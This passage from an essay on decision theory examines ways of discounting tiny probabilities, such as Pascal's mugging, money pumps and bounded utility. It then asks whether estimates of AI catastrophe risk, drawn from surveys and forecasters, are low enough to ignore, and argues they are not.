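*State discounting* ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. It drops both middle columns, finds a tie and correctly chooses B. But its verdicts depend on which options are being compared, as another of Kosonen's cases shows. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%:

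- Option X pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option Y always pays $10.
- Option Z pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

In a choice between X and Y, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is too high to ignore, so X is worth $20 and beats Y. Y beats Z because the only state in which Z does better has a probability of 1% and is ignored. Z beats X because the numbers 1 and 2 now lead to different results, so they form two states of 1% each, and both are ignored. The preferences are therefore cyclic. Comparing all three options at once avoids the cycle and favors Y, but then adding Z reverses the choice between X and Y. Comparing each option separately with the status quo repeats the mistake about A and B.

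*Stochastic discounting* uses the chance of gaining at least a given amount. Starting from the smallest gain, it counts each further increase until the chance of getting that much falls below the threshold. A and B both offer a 51% chance of at least $10 and too small a chance of $100, so they tie at $5.10 and the tie-breaker selects B. The hundred prizes are no problem either, since the chance of winning at least the smallest is 10⁻⁵.

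The gain can be measured either as the total value a person ends up with or as the change from the status quo. The first measure requires an objective zero point. It also means that Pascal can't ignore the mugger if he already thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, because his chance of ending up with at least 10¹⁸ happy days is then not small. Measuring from the status quo avoids this problem, but Kosonen notes that it sometimes requires preferring an option with worse overall odds.

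*Tail discounting* ranks the outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small probability at each end and averages the rest, as in a trimmed mean. It needs no zero point and also selects B, but it has the same problem about heaven. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting, including this one, leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

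Peterson's transformative rule seems closest to naive or state discounting, the versions with the most problems. He could adopt one of the later versions and make its limit vague, but those versions have a different problem.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose the threshold is again 10⁻⁶, and compare a 10⁻⁵ chance of 10¹² units with one unit for certain. The long shot has an expected value of 10 million units, so a discounter prefers it. Now suppose a wheel has a 5% chance of stopping on green, and the discounter receives the chosen option only if it does. The probability of the big prize falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold. The discounter now values the long shot at zero and the other option at 0.05 units, so the preference reverses. This violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance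 of the second, all else being equal.

The reversal makes a discounter vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together lose money. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays one unit if a wheel stops on green. You know that if it does, a dealer will offer to exchange your unit for the long shot, and you will accept because its probability will then be above the threshold. So before the spin, your ticket effectively gives you a 5% chance of the long shot, which you value at nothing. The dealer now offers to cancel the later exchange for 0.01 units. You pay, because the original ticket is worth 0.05 units to you, and 0.05 − 0.01 is better than nothing. But you could have kept that ticket for free by turning down both offers.

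One way out is to decide in advance to refuse the exchange and then stick to the plan. That seems bearable here, where it only means keeping a guaranteed unit. It is much worse in a case Kosonen describes. In it, the threshold is 2% and you have a 98% chance of receiving $1. In the other 2% of cases, you choose between nothing and a coin flip that either wins you $1 or loses you $1 million. The overall chance of losing the million is only 1%, so stochastic discounting ignores it and recommends the coin flip, which adds a 1% chance of winning $1. Sticking to that plan would mean accepting the coin flip even after learning that you were in the unlucky 2%.

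Few people will ever meet such a dealer, but the coin flip is alarming even without one, because the discounter would make the same plan however large the loss.

### Doing without a threshold

If value has no upper limit, someone who maximizes expected value without a probability threshold is committed to fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than a certain modest one. A case that Kosonen retells provides a strong argument for accepting this view. You have one year to live, and the devil offers you a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them, your chance of surviving the year is about 2 × 10⁻²².

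Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, a discounter who considers the trades one at a time accepts 13,808 of them and refuses the next. By then the chance of survival is about one in a million, so the threshold stops the trading far too late to help.

The usual alternative to ignoring small probabilities is to bound utilities. If nothing can be worth more than 10¹⁵ happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the mugger's prize is worth at most a tenth of a happy day, so Pascal should keep his wallet. Standard axioms of expected utility theory imply that a bound exists, as Peterson explains in his encyclopedia entry. But near the bound, extra lives add almost no utility. Kosonen compares two coin flips. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache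 on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the first number of lives is close enough to the bound, the first flip has higher expected utility, because the additional lives add less utility than the second headache subtracts. Posts that link to Yudkowsky's were still discussing both thresholds and bounded utilities in October 2025.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to do without either by requiring people only to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. This requirement seems too weak to be useful. For example, an even chance of winning 3 units or losing 1 doesn't dominate doing nothing, since it might leave you worse off.

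Tarsney takes into account uncertainty about everything the choice doesn't affect. Suppose you care about the total value in the world and are unsure of that total by thousands of units. Under suitable conditions, accepting the bet then raises the chance that the total will exceed any level you name, so you ought to accept it. Paying the mugger, by contrast, makes the total slightly worse in almost every case and better only in extremely rare ones, so paying dominates keeping the money only if your background uncertainty is far greater. Otherwise, you may either pay or refuse.

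This makes the cutoff less arbitrary, because it depends on how uncertain the person is about the rest of the world, but some people might still have to pay the mugger. Suppose Pascal's background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. He must then pay Bostrom's mugger only if the scale of the distribution is at least about 10¹⁶ happy days, which is the cost of paying divided by the probability that the mugger keeps his promise. That is a great deal of uncertainty for someone who cares only about his own life. But a trillion people with 25,000 happy days each would have more than that between them, so someone who cares about everyone, and is unsure whether humanity has a long future, might have to pay. The same person could refuse a mugger who was a million times less credible, whatever the mugger promised.

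## Whether AI catastrophe is improbable enough to ignore

Critics of efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe sometimes compare them to Pascal's mugging. Catastrophe here means human extinction or something about as bad, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. The critics may mean that the catastrophe is extremely improbable, that any one person has only a tiny chance of preventing it, or that nobody knows its probability well enough to act on it. These claims need separate answers, and only the first, if true, would make the catastrophe a de minimis risk in Peterson's sense.

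### Estimates of the risk

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is probably the best-known defender of a very low estimate. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he believes the probability is effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his figure as below 0.01% and links it to a scenario in which people don't build unfriendly AI.

Most published estimates are far higher. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The audience at the event, which was held at Harvard, gave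 a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are not a random sample.

As of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, though both were talking about catastrophe more broadly.

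Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political and economic events, have tended to give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. The next year, the organizers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics' estimate was about 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

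The table shows how many times larger some of these estimates are than three proposed thresholds: the 10⁻⁴ that some writers have used, the FDA's 10⁻⁶, and the 10⁻¹² that Peterson called truly negligible.

| Source of estimate | Probability | Relative to 10⁻⁴ | Relative to 10⁻⁶ | Relative to 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | 500 | 50,000 | 50 billion |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 3% | 300 | 30,000 | 30 billion |
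| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | 38 | 3,800 | 3.8 billion |
| Skeptics, 2023 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| LeCun | below 0.01% | below 1 | below 100 | below 100 million |

If the risk is a few percent, it is too large for any de minimis rule to apply, whether or not Peterson's critique is right. Even the skeptics' estimate is ten times the largest of the three thresholds. Only LeCun's estimate falls below that threshold, and a figure just under 0.01% would still be almost a hundred times the FDA's threshold.

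Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes the same point about Pascal's mugging. He accepts that a rule against ignoring tiny probabilities might forbid almost anything, but considers this irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". He proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before it can safely be ignored. His threshold therefore depends on severity, unlike the one in Peterson's 2002 definition. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is loose because the aviation figure is a rate per flight and the AI figure is a total. At the aviation rate, someone who took a thousand flights would run a total risk of about 10⁻⁴.

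Price also asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for being wrong. Suppose a skeptic is 99% sure that the risk is zero but puts the remaining 1% on the researchers' median estimate of 5%. The skeptic's overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, which is 500 times the FDA's threshold of one in a million. To get below that threshold, the skeptic would have to be more than 99.998% sure that the risk is zero.

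### Small risks that people already pay to reduce

Even a one-in-a-million risk can be worth some effort. In "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis takes one in a million as a conservative limit above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, and gives examples of precautions against risks of about that size. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes as a result. Airlines nevertheless use planes that can fly on one engine, train pilots in simulators for an engine failure, and have them plan for one before each takeoff. Engineers work to prevent building collapses, which may happen about once per million building-years or less. Astronomers look for "planet killer" asteroids, although the probability of one hitting the Earth is only about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per century.

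Lewis allows that some of these precautions may cost too much, but showing that would take an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly says it is hard to find a view that counts against the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also counting against seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

The aviation example also raises a problem for very low estimates of the risk from AI. As Lewis points out, accidents are rare partly because so many people work to prevent them. If LeCun's estimate is low because he expects engineers to avoid building dangerous systems, it can't be a reason for those engineers to stop thinking about the danger.

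Some versions of probability discounting might give weight to AI catastrophe even if its probability is very low. Tail discounting ignores only the best and worst possible outcomes, and Kosonen argues that near-term extinction is probably neither. There is a real chance that the future will go well, but also a real chance that it will contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. Extinction therefore ranks somewhere in the middle, and tail discounting gives it weight however improbable it is. She acknowledges that some people will see this as an objection to tail discounting.

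### One person's share

Someone who thinks the risk is several percent might still decline to work on it because one person can do so little. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. In its strongest form, as Kosonen states it, the argument is that the probability that a person will affect whether a catastrophe happens is so small that the person should ignore it.

Suppose 100,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each reduces it by 10⁻⁷. Under a threshold of 10⁻⁶, each may treat that contribution as zero and quit, and if they all do, the whole reduction is lost. With eight billion lives at stake, their work would have saved 80 million people in expectation, or 800 per worker. The example of the towns and the chemical raises the same problem, except that people there ignore their share of the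 harm rather than their share of the prevention.

Kosonen's own example is a donor, Shivani, with $10,000 to give away. She could buy malaria nets, which would save about 2.5 lives. Or she could fund AI safety. Kosonen assumes, conservatively, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century and that $1 billion would cut this by a hundredth. Shivani's donation is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it lowers the probability by

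0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰.

The donation has a higher expected value than the nets if more than 25 billion people would otherwise live in the far future. Kosonen calculates that this requires humanity to last about 265 years on average, so the case for donating does not depend on remote possibilities such as settling space. But under a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the donation has no value and Shivani should buy the nets. Monton's threshold is so low that she would still have to count the donation's value.

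To decide in favor of nets, Shivani has to sort the possibilities into three: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, it causes one only if she doesn't donate, or it causes none either way. She then ignores the second. Kosonen objects that this grouping is arbitrary. Catastrophes could happen in many ways, and if Shivani listed each separately, she might ignore them all, as with the hundred prizes, even when her total chance of preventing one was high.

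Ignoring the middle possibility is also a form of state discounting, which can lead to cyclic preferences when someone compares options two at a time. Kosonen gives an example of such a cycle, in which the options are malaria nets and two AI safety programs.

### Judging contributions together

Kosonen's more general reply uses the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. The operators of many defense systems could each try to stop it at a small cost. Each attempt has only a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, people who discount small probabilities have to consider whether everyone's efforts together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

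Several moral theories could support this. Perhaps groups have reasons to act that carry over to their members, or perhaps people should follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it. But Kosonen finds several difficulties with judging contributions collectively:

- It is unclear who belongs to the group. Children, animals, future generations and intelligent aliens are all possible members, and leaving anyone out can recreate the original problem between that party and everyone else.
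- What a person should do comes to depend on the choices of strangers, possibly in distant galaxies. An operator should try to stop the asteroid if enough others face the same choice, but not if nobody else does.
- Nobody knows how many other people face such choices, or how similar the choices have to be. It is also unclear whether the others must actually contribute or only have the opportunity.

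She doesn't try to resolve these difficulties. If they can be resolved, she argues, Shivani should count her donation. If they can't, discounting leads groups into disasters they could have avoided, which is a good reason to reject it. Someone very attached to thresholds could accept those disasters, but it would be odd to do so for the sake of common sense.

However, on her conservative assumptions, spending the whole $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 10⁻⁵. That exceeds a threshold of 10⁻⁶ but not Buffon's 10⁻⁴, so a group that used Buffon's threshold could still ignore its combined effect. If the initial risk were the researchers' estimate of 5%, the same spending would lower the probability by 5 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds both thresholds.

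### A pint for the mugger

Counting every small chance of saving humanity has its own dangers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who has read the research on existential risk and meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub. The mugger says a secret organization is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the mugger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing a vaccine but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy the mugger a pint.

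Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if there is a plague, gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁵. About 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, and he pays. (Balfour's mugger values this at 200 days, but a tenth of the 20,000-day life he assumes is 2,000.)

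The mugger then warns Pascal that every other choice he makes will be like this one, even where he buys his groceries. Pascal hopes that the remote effects cancel out. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and that any difference left over will outweigh the ordinary reasons for choosing.

A threshold of 10⁻¹² would let Pascal refuse the pint and Shivani still count her donation. But if she gave $10 instead of $10,000, her contribution would be 10⁻¹³ and she would have to ignore it too. Judging contributions collectively explains the difference better. Small donations to AI safety can add up to a substantial effect, whereas a million pints would do no more good than one, because any benefit depends on whether the mugger's story is true. Kosonen makes the same point about Bostrom's mugger. Even if an enormous number of people paid him, the chance that any of them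 would be rewarded would stay tiny, since either he has magic powers or he doesn't.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no sound basis for their estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, while the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters was too close to zero to see on the graph.

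A forecaster's good record on other questions also does little to show that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone noticing.

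Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that probability is poorly suited to AI risk and recommends reporting two other numbers. "Belief" measures the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. His example is a die with one starred side, two blank sides, and three that nobody has seen. The Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, while judging by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

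An estimate of 25% for AI catastrophe could likewise reflect solid evidence, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.25 each, or almost complete ignorance, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn's distinction shows why a lack of evidence is a poor reason to call a risk de minimis. To ignore a risk safely, one needs evidence that it won't happen, which means a low Plausibility and not just a low Belief.

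### How sure the expert has to be

Carter and Peterson had raised a similar problem in 2014. Suppose an expert estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion probability of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. They call the one in a billion a first-order probability and the 1% a **second-order probability**, the probability that the first-order estimate is correct. They say it would be ridiculous to call this risk de minimis, since the true figure could be much higher. Decision-makers therefore need both a threshold for the risk and a way to account for the estimate's reliability, and Carter and Peterson argue that both of the obvious ways to do the latter fail.

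One way is to combine the two probabilities into a single number. Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, which is clearly wrong because the risk looks smaller the less anyone trusts the estimate. Using the probability that the substance is *safe* instead gives 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁹), or just under 1%, so less trust in the estimate makes the substance look less safe. But Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer the second calculation, and they expect other ways of combining the numbers to run into the same conflict.

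The alternative is to keep two thresholds. For example, a risk might count as de minimis if the estimate is below 10⁻⁶ and the expert is at least 95% sure of it. A substance with an estimated risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and a confidence of 95.1% would then count as de minimis. A substance with a confidence of 94.9% would not, even if its estimated risk were 10⁻¹², almost a million times lower. Peterson's 2002 paper objected that a single threshold is arbitrary, and the same objection applies to both numbers here. Carter and Peterson add that it seems arbitrary to stop at second-order probabilities, since one could also ask how reliable those are, and so on without end.

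Steglich-Petersen replied in the same journal, *Erkenntnis*, with *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*. He agrees that two thresholds are hopeless but defends calculating the probability of safety. Many versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. If the proposer has to show that the activity is safe, then the probability of safety is the right one to calculate, and doubt should lower it.

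He also points out that doubt about an estimate does not by itself make a risk larger. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of thunderstorms, but you aren't sure whether it was for Baltimore, where you live, or for Chicago. Your doubt gives you as much reason to think the chance in Baltimore is below 80% as above it. His own solution, like Carter and Peterson's puzzle, works only if people assume danger until someone shows otherwise.

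Steglich-Petersen's answer makes sense as a rule about who has to prove what, but it gives the substance only a 1% chance of being safe, and so a 99% chance of causing cancer, which nobody in the example believes. Both multiplications leave out the risk if the expert is wrong, because the first treats the substance as harmless in that case and the second treats it as certain to cause cancer.

The usual way to fill the gap is to average over the alternatives. Suppose the other 99% of belief goes to a probability of 10⁻⁴. The overall probability is then

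0.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

That is about 100,000 times the expert's estimate and 100 times the FDA's threshold, so the risk is not de minimis. If the other 99% goes to 10⁻¹² instead, the overall figure is about 10⁻¹¹, so doubt lowers the estimate. Averaging therefore avoids the first half of Carter and Peterson's dilemma without assuming danger or safety. But it requires someone to specify the alternatives and how likely each one is, which is difficult with little evidence.

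Doubt will often lower an estimate of AI risk, because many of the estimates are high. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accounted for uncertainty about the quantities behind a forecast and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%, for a contest that used a range of 7% to 35%. Similarly, someone who starts with Bengio's 20% but then shifts half their belief to the skeptics' 0.1% ends up with an estimate of about 10%.

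Doubting such an estimate isn't enough to bring the risk below a de minimis threshold, however. Even if every alternative estimate were zero, the overall probability would fall below one in a million only if someone gave the 20% estimate less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right. People who think the probabilities are too uncertain to use can hardly be that confident that the estimate is wrong.

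Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they don't claim that the risk is negligible. They object to governments restricting AI development based on numbers that those governments can't justify to the public, and they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Price puts it on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, but through policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked in reply whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.
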